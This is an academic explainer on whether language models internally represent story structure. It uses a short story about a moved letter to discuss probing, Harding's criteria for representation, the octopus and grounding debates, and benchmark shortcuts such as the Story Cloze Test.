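# Do language models represent narrative structure, and what would count as evidence

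## What it would mean for a language model to represent a story

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models and write fluent stories in which characters keep their names, a lost key turns up again, and a quarrel in the first scene has consequences in the last. How the models do this is an open question. A model might hold an internal record of what has happened, such as where each object is, who knows about it, and what led to what. Or it might rely on patterns of wording, since its training text contains many stories in which similar sentences follow one another.

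Researchers have asked language models questions about stories, examined and altered the numbers inside the models, and compared the models with human readers. To evaluate the results, we need a rough idea of how a model works and of what a story contains apart from its words. We also need a definition of "represent", a word that machine learning researchers and philosophers use quite differently.

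### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026). The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. At this point, the vector for a word such as "letter" contains no information about the surrounding story.

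A language model processes the text of a story through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the heads as working in parallel, each learning its own kind of retrieval. One head might copy the name "Ben" into the vector of a later "his". A second component, the multilayer perceptron, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both components add their results to the vector, so it accumulates information from layer to layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

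After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model is trained on existing text, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the objective as predicting the next token of a sequence from the tokens before it. That objective contains no labels for events, characters or places. If hidden states come to hold information about these, it is probably because the information helps with prediction.

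A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's hidden states, without changing the model. They collect hidden states from many texts, label each with the correct answer, train the classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. A good score shows the property can be recovered from the states, but a probe can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the model.

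An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's internal activity. Researchers predict how the output should change if a particular internal state has a particular function, alter that state, and compare the new output with the prediction. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so researchers usually intervene to test whether the model uses it.

### A letter, a desk and a coat

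Here is a complete, if very short, story:

> Ana opened the desk to fetch the letter. Ben had moved it to his coat an hour earlier, while she was out.

A reader can take from it at least five kinds of thing, and a model could have some of them without the others.

At the shallowest level, a model represents wording cues such as "earlier", "while" and the "had" in "had moved". It can classify these as time expressions without placing any event on a timeline. Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) probed for categories at this level in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*. They labelled words in the opening chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*, applying the "time" label to explicit markers such as "yesterday" and "now". They deliberately did not try to reconstruct timelines.

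World state is the set of facts that hold in the story at a given moment. When Ana opens the desk, the letter is in Ben's coat. Neither sentence states this, but it follows from the move an hour earlier and the assumption that nobody has touched the letter since. World state can change as the story goes on, and two hours before Ana's search the letter was presumably in the desk.

Ana thinks the letter is in the desk. Her belief is also unstated, but we can infer it because she was out when Ben took the letter and she goes to the desk to fetch it. The example is useful mainly because her belief is false. In most stories, most characters are right about where things are, so a system that tracked only the facts would answer most questions about belief correctly.

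A story also has an event order and a telling order. An event here is a change of state in a character, between characters or in the story's world. The event order is the sequence in which these changes happen: Ana goes out, Ben moves the letter, Ana comes back, Ana opens the desk. The telling order is the order on the page, where the desk comes first and Ana's return is not mentioned.

The last level is plot, which involves interpreting why things happened and what is likely to happen next. Most readers will suspect that Ben has hidden the letter and that Ana is about to find out. This goes well beyond the words, since Ben may have pocketed the letter to post it. Plot is the hardest level for an experimenter to write an answer key for.

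The distinction between events and their telling is old. *Narrative Constitution* (Scheffel, 2010), a handbook article on narratology (the study of narrative form), traces the modern version to Russian critics of the 1920s, who separated the *fabula*, the chain of events, from the *sujet*, the events as the work presents them. One of these critics, Boris Tomashevsky, defined the sujet as "how the reader has learnt about it". French theorists of the 1960s recast the pair as *histoire* and *discours* (story and discourse), which the American critic Seymour Chatman described as the "what" and the "how" of a narrative. Discourse in this sense includes perspective and style as well as order. Narratologists use the term anachrony when the order of telling differs from the order of events. Piper and Bagga (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*, had language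 models mark this feature in passages of prose. The second sentence of the letter story is a flashback, the most common type of anachrony.

The novelist E. M. Forster instead distinguished story from plot, by causation. For Forster, "The king died and then the queen died" is a story, and adding that she died of grief makes it a plot, because one event now causes the other. His "story" is therefore not the "story" of story and discourse, and Scheffel warns against treating the two schemes as equivalent. By Forster's test, the letter story is partly a plot, because it includes the reason Ana will not find the letter but omits the reason Ben took it.

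One later scheme in Scheffel's survey, by the narratologist Wolf Schmid, has four tiers. Readers can observe only the finished presentation and reach the other three by abstraction. A model that learns from text is in much the same position, and some theorists hold that it can never learn meaning from text alone.

### What human readers build

Until the early 1980s, many psychologists thought that understanding a text meant forming a mental representation of the text itself. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) reviews the work that changed this view. The central idea of that work is the situation model, a reader's mental representation of the situation a text describes rather than of its words.

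A 1972 experiment by John Bransford and colleagues shows the difference. People heard a sentence about three turtles resting *on* a log while a fish swam beneath *them*. In a later memory test, many wrongly recognised a version in which the fish swam beneath *it*, the log. People who had heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log rarely made this mistake. The wording changed from "them" to "it" in both cases, but the two versions describe the same scene only when the turtles are on the log. The listeners had evidently remembered the scene rather than the exact wording.

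A 1987 experiment by Arthur Glenberg and colleagues applied the same logic to a changing scene. A character either put on a sweatshirt before going jogging or took it off. Two sentences later, readers were slower to recognise the word "sweatshirt" if the character had left it behind, although the word was equally far back in the text. Both experiments vary the situation while keeping the wording nearly fixed, as do the better experiments on language models.

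Zwaan and Radvansky describe situation models along five dimensions: time, space, causation, intention and protagonist. On their account, a reader treats each clause as an event and connects it to the events already in the model. The more dimensions the new event shares with relevant parts of the model, the easier it is to fit in. The second sentence of the letter story is fairly hard to fit in because it jumps back an hour and changes the protagonist from Ana to Ben. The letter, Ana's unfinished goal of fetching it, and the causal link between Ben's act and her coming disappointment connect the two sentences. Belief is not one of the five dimensions, so a reader would have to represent Ana's mistake as part of the protagonist or her intention.

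The order in which a story is told adds to the difficulty. Readers assume by default that events happened in the order they are told, which linguists call the iconicity assumption. Zwaan and Radvansky report that when the two orders differ, people read more slowly and answer fewer comprehension questions correctly.

Human readers also track only part of a story. Zwaan and Radvansky found good evidence that people routinely follow causes, goals, protagonists and time, but no strong evidence that they follow spatial layout unless asked to. Location seems to matter to readers when it affects what happens. In one experiment, people recognised the word "pushpin" faster if the story had made it likely that the heroine would step on it. Some tasks don't require a situation model at all. For example, readers told to proofread a passage stopped inferring the characters' motives. Zwaan (2015), in *Situation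 models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, adds that comprehension varies in depth and that a shallow understanding is often enough.

It is sensible to judge a model by how well it tracks the details that matter to the story. A model that loses track of every lamp and chair in a novel may be doing no worse than a person, but losing track of a letter that the plot depends on would be a more serious failure. Next-token prediction is probably more like reading for the story at some tokens and more like proofreading at others. Grammar and common phrases narrow the choice a good deal after "Ben had moved it to his", while having kept track of the letter helps after "Ana reached into Ben's coat and found the".

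### Harding's three criteria

In machine learning, any hidden state counts as a "representation", so in that sense a language model trivially represents every story it processes. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding wants a stricter sense, in which saying that a model represents something helps explain what the model does. Harding sets three criteria, Information, Use and Misrepresentation, and proposes a test for each.

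She divides a model in two at some layer. The part below the cut turns a text into a hidden state, and the part above turns the hidden state into an output. She also defines a task, which is a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. She then asks whether the hidden states for all the inputs, taken together, represent some property of those inputs.

Information requires that the states carry information about the property. Harding measures this as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the property:

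I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the hidden state, H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a low error sets a minimum on how much information h contains about Z. In a large set of stories like Ana's, where the letter ends up in a desk half the time and in a coat the other half, H(Z) is one bit. If a probe's average error is 0.2 bits on stories it was not fitted to, the hidden states contain at least 0.8 bits of information about where the letter is.

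The letter story alone therefore cannot establish Information, because a single state carries information only as part of a pattern across many stories. It also matters which token's state is examined. A GPT-type model works from left to right, so it computes the state at "desk" before Ben enters the story, and no later sentence can change that state. If the model registers the move at all, the evidence will be in the states of later tokens, from "coat" onward.

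Use requires that the model draw on the information to do its task. To test this, Harding would remove only that information from the state and check whether the model's performance suffers in the expected way. Suppose the model continues "The letter is now in the" with "coat" at 90 percent probability. After researchers erase the letter's location from the state, the model should give "coat" and "desk" about equal probability, and it should still answer "Ana" when asked who opened the desk. If it switches to "pocket" or to gibberish, researchers can't conclude anything about location, because the erasure has probably damaged something else.

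Leaving everything else in place is hard because one state holds information about many properties at once, and nobody knows in advance how the upper layers use any of it. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the upper layers. The intervention must reduce how much every plausible probe can recover about the letter's location, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. No experiment can fully meet that condition, because there are always more probes to train and more properties to check, so Harding treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree.

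A state can misrepresent the story only if it can be wrong in a way that explains the model's errors. Suppose the letter is in the coat, but the model answers "desk" when asked where it really is. The model's states may carry no information about the location, in which case it guessed. They may hold "coat", and something else produced the answer. Or they may hold "desk", and the model used this wrong record as it would normally use a correct one. Harding's test is to push the state toward "coat" while holding other properties steady. If the answer then becomes "coat", the wrong record explains the error.

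This is harder in the letter story, because a location probe that returns "desk" may have found the model's mistaken record of where the letter is. If the researchers trained the probe on stories in which belief and fact agree, it may equally have found a correct record of where Ana thinks the letter is. Harding recommends testing correlated properties on inputs where they differ, as belief and fact do in the letter story. She also allows that when two properties cannot be separated, there may be no fact of the matter about which one the state represents.

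Other philosophers accept most of this but dispute parts of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, so a finding about one task may not apply to another. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which is about what models themselves might believe, also finds that criterion redundant for its purposes and adds two others, coherence and uniformity. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict account of information, a state can carry only true information, which would leave no room for error. Harding's statistical measure avoids that problem because a state can belong to a generally reliable pattern and still be wrong in one case.

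There are good reasons to keep both of the disputed features for stories. A model may use a record when continuing a story but ignore it when answering questions about the story, and a test that can trace a wrong answer to a wrong record is more informative than a count of right answers. Harding's account applies to properties of the input text, and she deliberately sets aside the large question of whether a model's states refer to anything outside language. That omission matters less for fiction than it would elsewhere, since Ana's letter exists only in the text.

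### Why one level does not bring the next

In ordinary fiction the five levels are correlated. Past-perfect verbs mark earlier events, characters mostly know where their things are, and missing letters usually signal trouble. A system can therefore answer correctly at one level using only information from a shallower one. The table lists a shortcut of this kind for each level above wording cues, along with a change to the letter story that makes the shortcut fail.

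| Level | Shortcut that gives the right answer | Change that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| World state | Name the last container in the text | Add that Ben left his keys in the drawer |
| Character belief | Name the place in the sentence that contains "Ana" | Ana opens the desk for stamps, having watched Ben take the letter |
| Event order | Reverse the two events whenever "earlier" appears | Use clock times: Ana opens the desk at noon, Ben moves the letter at eleven |
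| Plot | Match a missing letter to the stock theme of concealment | Add that Ben took the letter to post it for her |

The last change removes the concealment, even though the letter is still in the coat, Ana is still mistaken and the events happen in the same order. So a system could represent the three middle levels correctly and still get the plot wrong. It could also get the plot right without representing the levels below it. Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish situation models from schemas, which represent stereotyped situations, such as what usually happens in a restaurant. The hidden letter is also a stereotype, so a model could recognise the type and write a convincing scene of discovery without any record of where this particular letter is.

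A model can likewise meet one of Harding's criteria without meeting another, even for a single property. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of nearly identical stories, one of which contained a contradiction, such as a committed vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger. A probe on the hidden states at the contradictory sentence could tell the two versions apart about 80 percent of the time. But four of the six models tested rated the two versions less than a point apart on average on a seven-point coherence scale, so the information the probe detected had little effect on their ratings.

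The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from only 25 pairs of stories. The models were also more sensitive to events that clashed with a setting, such as rain in a desert, than to acts that clashed with a character's established traits. Human readers did not show this difference. General knowledge is enough to know that deserts are dry, but facts such as Mary being a vegetarian or Ben having the letter are true only in their stories.

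## Arguments about whether meaning can be learned from text alone

A model trained only on text must have learned even its general knowledge from text, such as the fact that letters fit into coats. According to one influential argument, no amount of text can teach a model what any of it means. The argument grew out of a blog post and a long Twitter dispute in 2018, a history Julian Michael recounts in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020).

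### Forms, intents and an octopus

The standard statement of the argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU is natural language understanding). They call any observable realisation of language its form, whether ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Meaning, in their sense, is a relation between forms and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

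Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M, which contains every pair (e, i) in which expression e can evoke communicative intent i. A communicative intent is a purpose for which someone speaks, such as passing on a fact or asking for help. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. If Ana asks about the letter and Ben answers "My coat's in the hall", he wants her to look in the pocket. She works this out from the conventional meaning of the sentence and from what she knows about Ben and the situation. Bender and Koller hold that conventional meaning also connects language to things outside it, because it must be possible to test a sentence for truth against some model of the world.

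They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They argue that these strings supply E but not the intents or the things that words are about, so the model has no way to learn how E connects to either, however much text it trains on.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment, the octopus test. Two English speakers, A and B, wash up on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

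How long O goes undetected depends on the subject. Small talk is easy, because a reply only has to fit the conversation so far. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, O can reply "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. A may find this meaningful, but in Bender and Koller's view she supplies all the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help. Bender and Koller argue that O could not give her useful advice, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" to actual objects.

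Bender and Koller add two simpler examples. In the first, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without access to a compiler or to sample inputs and outputs for any program. It then has to run a program. In the second, a model trains on English text and many photographs, with nothing linking the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that these tests are unfair and focus on the reason, which is that the training data lack what the tests require.

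### How the predictions have fared

Bender and Koller argue that training on form alone cannot, in principle, teach meaning as they define it. They also predict that a system trained this way will fail any sufficiently sensitive test of its behaviour, but that prediction has held up poorly.

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the language model GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four contained a number (seven, six, ten and five), and none was right. They judged that no pure language model could solve the problem. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, notes that language models have since learned to add integers. He thinks the prediction failed because Bender and Koller underrated what a learner can achieve by preferring simple explanations of its data.

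GPT-2 did no better when asked about the bear attack. One continuation advised the victim to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Current chatbots give sensible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, had already noted that chatbots could answer sensibly about coconut catapults, and in their retelling the castaways might never notice the octopus.

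The quantity of text probably explains much of the change. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, agree that an octopus with only two castaways' chat to learn from would be stuck. They then imagine connecting it to a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. Bender and Koller had already rejected a reply of this kind, arguing that people constantly find new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. But this assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise; if it can generalise, it doesn't need an infinite list.

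None of this refutes the claim in principle, and it is hard to see what behaviour could. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples. If such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, they write, the lesson might be that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could say the same of a model that does sums correctly or explains how to fight off a bear with two sticks. Failure would also prove little, since many fluent English speakers could not explain how to fight off the bear. Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, observe that even humans may fail such a test.

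### What a learner can get from assertions

Real Java code contains some clues about what programs do, such as unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code behaves as intended. In Python, the line `assert x == 3` straight after `x = 3` hints at what the single equals sign does. Bender and Koller accept that such tests provide partial grounding for a learner built to recognise them. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning an ideal learner could acquire from clues of this kind.

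They allow the learner to ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always receives a true answer. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ, where the context is the text to its left and right. An assertion query returns:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The learner makes a finite number of queries and builds a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, which cannot make queries, then compares two representations and decides whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner succeeds if these decisions are right for every valid pair, in every context, in every language of the class under study, even if it cannot identify the values themselves.

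Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since "2+6" equals eight in any longer sum. The learner can always succeed with these languages. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each equals "2+6". The search must end because "2+6" is itself on the list, but it stops earlier, at "8", and the learner records that position. When it repeats the search for "4+4", it stops at the same position, so the two records match. This match holds everywhere because context makes no difference in this language. The learner can therefore sort every sum by its value without being told what a number is.

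Most languages are not strongly transparent. In Python, `x` can be 2 in one program and 6 in another, and in English "his coat" belongs to whichever man the passage is about. To show the problem this can cause, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages called LEQ. Every program in these languages defines a function, `leq()`, that checks whether n < M, and then prints either `leq()` or `True`. The number n appears in the program and varies between programs. M is fixed within each language, but its value does not appear in any program. The family contains one language for each whole-number value of M and one in which M is infinite.

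The learner has to represent, for every n, whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`. Suppose m is infinite, so that `leq()` is always true. The learner tries n = 10, n = 500 and n = 1,000, and finds each time that the values are the same. At some point it must stop and settle on its representations. If m were 1,001, it would have received the same answers and built the same representations, but `leq()` would be false from n = 1,001 upward. The representations must therefore be wrong for at least one of the two languages. More queries don't help, because if N is the largest number the learner tries, it can't distinguish the infinite language from one with m = N + 1.

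This is a worst-case result, and it depends on n having no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty queries for numbers up to a million. Their definition also allows no errors. A learner that guessed after a thousand agreements that `leq()` is always true might go wrong only on enormous numbers, yet it would count as a failure. Merrill and colleagues suggest future work on a version that tolerates errors. Guerzhoy's preference for simple explanations can help a learner make good guesses, but good guesses don't meet the theorem's definition unless they are certain to be right.

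The obstacle also has less to do with text than the paper's title suggests. Someone who could run the programs would have the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller's Java learner lacks, but seeing `True` printed for 10, 500 and 1,000 would bring them no closer to knowing m. Only direct access to the value of M would help. The obstacle is the old problem of inferring an unlimited rule from a limited number of cases, which people who can see the world also face.

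Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages. They expect English to be harder than code, partly because the value of a word such as "that" can depend on things outside the text. Fiction may be easier, since the letter's location depends mainly on the story's earlier text. Their positive result also does not show that ordinary text is sufficient, because a learner cannot get a truthful answer to every question from a collection of text.

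### Does meaning require reference?

Bender and Koller's argument relies heavily on their definition of meaning, and several replies start there. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that many meaningful terms refer to nothing. We understand "aphid-sized accordion", and we can reason that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio. They also note that a postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house. On their view, something is a stamp because of how it relates to other concepts: people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Philosophers call this a conceptual role.

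A model that has learned these connections has learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill think text is a reasonable place to learn them because human concepts shaped it, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shapes them. They don't claim that text supplies everything. Reference is part of the role of some concepts, and the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. If they are right that meaning lies in the relations among internal states, researchers have to examine those states to settle the question, because a model's training data and design aren't enough.

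Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, treat reference as part of meaning but deny that it requires contact with the thing referred to. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they would not have said anything. But suppose a student called Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in an article that is his only source on the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. His claim is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. If language models belong to that community, their words refer too. Mandelkern and Linzen think appearances favour this conclusion but do not claim to have settled it.

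Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say, who ask whether a model can learn how words relate to things. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words have that relation, which they could have even if the model has no access to it. A model could refer to Peano just as Luke does and still lose track of a letter within two sentences, so inherited reference is weak evidence about whether the model represents narrative structure.

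Sahlgren and Carlsson object to treating understanding as a single thing that a system either has or lacks, which they call the singleton fallacy. They distinguish knowledge of how words combine from the abilities to recognise things, grasp intentions and carry out actions. If someone carrying a heavy load calls out "Door!", for example, a listener may know what a door is but miss the request and reply "Yes, it is" instead of opening it. They argue that a text-only model could learn how words combine but would never recognise an actual bear. If grasping intentions were the only test, a scripted restaurant-booking program that sorts replies into fixed categories would count as understanding language better than a model that excels at reading comprehension.

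*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière take reference seriously and ask how a model's vectors could have it. They start from an example by Stevan Harnad, who described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would only ever get from one unknown string to another. Language models compute with vectors rather than symbols, but if the vectors relate only to other vectors, they seem to be no better off. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five things that researchers have meant by "grounding":

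| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word to | Example for "letter" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | An actual letter |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptions and actions | The look of an envelope, the feel of tearing it open |
| Relational | Other words | "Stamp", "envelope", "post" |
| Communicative | What another speaker understands | Ana and Ben establishing which letter they mean |
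| Epistemic | A store of information | An encyclopedia entry on letters |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. This applies to images as well, since even a model trained on recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard and done would have only recordings. They conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

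Similar structure is not sufficient either. Some models' vectors for colour words are arranged in roughly the same way as the colours themselves, but mappings between any two sets are easy to find, so a mapping alone cannot make the vectors about colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière add two requirements. An internal state must carry information about a thing through a causal chain, and the system must have acquired the function of representing that thing correctly, so that it can also misrepresent it.

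Human writing can provide the chain of causes, since the world affects what people write. Most people know about enriched uranium only through others, yet their words still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the function mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people rank a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If people reward truthfulness, the model's success depends partly on facts outside the text.

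It is less clear what this adds for a story. No fact outside the story makes it true that the letter is in Ben's coat, and a person ranking the answers can check them only against the story. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that the form of language reflects the world. They give the example that narratives tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Human readers assume this order too, but the assumption is wrong for the letter story and any other story with a flashback. A model could use this tendency to guess the order of events correctly most of the time without any record of the events.

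### Similar structure in text, images and brains

A newer argument is that text contains more information about the world than the octopus test suggests. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review studies that compare vectors computed from text, images, sound and brain recordings. The vectors tend to be arranged similarly across these sources, so if "cat" is closer to "kitten" than to "truck" in one, the same is likely to be true in another.

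In one of the studies, a simulated learner that knew about 21 pairs of words and images had to match two new words to two new images, using only their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80 percent of the time, and about 90 percent once it knew 83 pairs. Another study matched a vision model's categories to a language model's without any known pairs and reached 51 percent accuracy on a test with ten categories, where guessing would give 10 percent.

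The study without known pairs bears directly on Bender and Koller's example of text and unlinked photographs, because it recovered some of the links from structure alone. Ramidi and Scharp imagine giving the octopus a camera. It could compute vectors for its pictures, find the transformation that best lines them up with the castaways' words, and so work out what "coconut" refers to, though counting the jumping dogs in a picture would require much more.

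Some of the evidence is weak. In a study of people listening to stories, the correlations between word vectors and brain responses were positive but only about 0.06 to 0.09. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the methods may create some of the similarity, because they apply much the same mathematics to every kind of data. Most of these comparisons also concern concepts in general, which limits what they can show about narrative. A model could know how letters, desks and coats are related without knowing whether Ana's letter is in the desk or the coat.

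### What sceptics say now

Sceptics still hold that language models do not understand language. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, groups them with image and video generators as machines for producing synthetic media. Bender and Hanna (2025) write that models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes this line and dismisses it, on the grounds that a five-year-old can use language well without being able to draw a parse tree. Bender and Hanna's objection is about understanding and intent, so this reply does not address it, though it is a fair answer to linguists who judge models by theories of grammar.

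Their position is associated with the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 to describe systems that string words together by probability. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on it that year.

*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) gives a different reason for scepticism. It cites evidence that models do not distinguish normal English from English written backwards, and concludes that we can learn nothing from them about how humans acquire language. Even if that is right, a model could learn language very differently from humans and still keep track of which character has the letter.

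### Ana does not exist

Fiction helps to separate reference from structure. Ana, Ben and the letter do not exist, so no reader has ever had contact with them. If that prevented understanding, nobody could understand a novel. Similarly, Ramidi and Scharp point out that the word for "dragon" has similar neighbours in English and Portuguese vector spaces, such as the words for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons do not exist. Bender and Koller also allow for fiction, since they say communicative intents can be about "a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind".

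Much of the letter story consists of relations among the things it describes. Suppose we replace the nouns with invented ones, so that Ana opens the *dax* to fetch the *blick*, which Ben moved to his *wug* an hour earlier, while she was out. A reader can still say where the blick is, where Ana thinks it is, and which event came first. The reader needs to understand "moved" and "earlier", but doesn't need to know what a dax looks like. A model might therefore learn from text to keep track of what is in a desk, even if it cannot learn from text what a desk is.

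Bender and Koller write that a system could perhaps learn semantic dependency graphs from form alone. These graphs record relations such as who did what to whom, but Bender and Koller don't call them meaning because they don't connect language to anything outside it. A model's record of a story might be a more elaborate version of such a graph. Sceptics could then accept evidence that a model tracks the letter and still deny that it understands the story.

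Their stronger answer is that stories depend on the world for most of their content. The version with the blick has lost most of its plot. Readers of the original know from their own lives that a coat leaves the house when its owner does, that a letter may contain a secret, and that people mind when someone takes their post, so authors can leave these things out.

People also tell stories for a reason. The letter story begins at the desk so that the reader shares Ana's expectation for one sentence before finding out that it is false. Understanding this requires recognizing what the teller intended, and on Bender and Koller's account the text leaves out intent. A coherent story from a machine would not impress them much, since they granted from the beginning that the octopus could make coherent small talk. A reader who finds the story moving may be supplying all of its meaning, as A did with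 the reply about her catapult.

This seems right about the purpose of a story and at least partly right about plot. It is less convincing about background knowledge, because many texts describe people leaving in their coats, and a model could learn the pattern from those. It is weakest for world state, belief and event order, which depend mostly on relations within the story. Small talk is also much easier to keep coherent than a novel. Fifty pages later, a model can reliably say where the letter is only if it has kept track of the letter, can work out the location again from the earlier text, or finds a clue in the recent wording. We can't determine which of these happens from arguments about reference, but we can from experiments, including some that train small models only on records of a simple world.

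Most current chatbots are trained on images, code and human feedback as well as ordinary prose, so they do not learn from form alone. Bender and Koller explicitly allow that such data can provide some grounding, so a chatbot's success does not in principle count against their claim. Code comes with tests and sample outputs, and people who prefer coherent stories may reward a model for remembering where the letter went. If researchers find the letter's location in a chatbot's hidden states, they still will not know whether the model learned to track it from text alone. To find out, they would have to repeat the test on a model trained only to predict ordinary prose.

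## What models' answers and their own stories show

The simplest way to test whether a language model has followed a story is to ask it questions and mark the answers. This works on any model, including commercial ones whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect. But a model can answer correctly without relying on the story, as researchers discovered with an early test of plot.

### Choosing an ending without the story

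In the Story Cloze Test, introduced in 2016, a system reads the first four sentences of a five-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to get the attention of a girl at work, she tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him more. The right ending is that she gives him a second chance, and the wrong one is "John was happy about being rejected."

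The designers tried hard to rule out shortcuts. The same crowd worker wrote both endings for a story, so differences between writers could not reveal the right one, and each ending had to make sense on its own. Nine simple methods scored about 50 percent, or chance, while people scored 100 percent.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple classifier using only the length of each ending and the short runs of words and letters in it, without the story's first four sentences. It identified the correct ending in 72.4 percent of cases, 2.3 points below the best system at the time.

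The classifier succeeded because people write differently when asked for a wrong ending. The wrong endings were slightly shorter, with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". These clues show which instruction the writer was following but are unrelated to what happened to John.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried a small language model that did read the story. They gave each ending this score:

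p(ending | story) / p(ending)

The ratio is the probability of the ending after the story divided by its probability with no story before it. The division removes the advantage of endings that would be likely in any context. The model chose correctly 67.7 percent of the time with this ratio, and only 55 percent with only the first probability. Both figures are lower than that of the classifier that was not given the story.

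A test of plot needs a control in which the model answers the questions without seeing the story. If the score barely drops, the test measures something other than reading. According to *NarraBench* (2025), most tests of narrative understanding still use multiple-choice questions, although researchers increasingly doubt that these reliably measure comprehension.

### Questions about whole novels

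In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) made style a much less useful clue by asking people who had read a recent novel to write a true claim about it and a nearly identical false one. The test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels. All but four of the novels were published in 2023 or 2024, which made them less likely to be in models' training data.

One pair of claims on NoCha's website is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. According to one claim, a character called Nusis can work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and according to the other, she cannot. The second is true, because the "key" is really a cure for a poison. The two claims share nearly all their words, so a system without this fact about the plot can only guess which is true.

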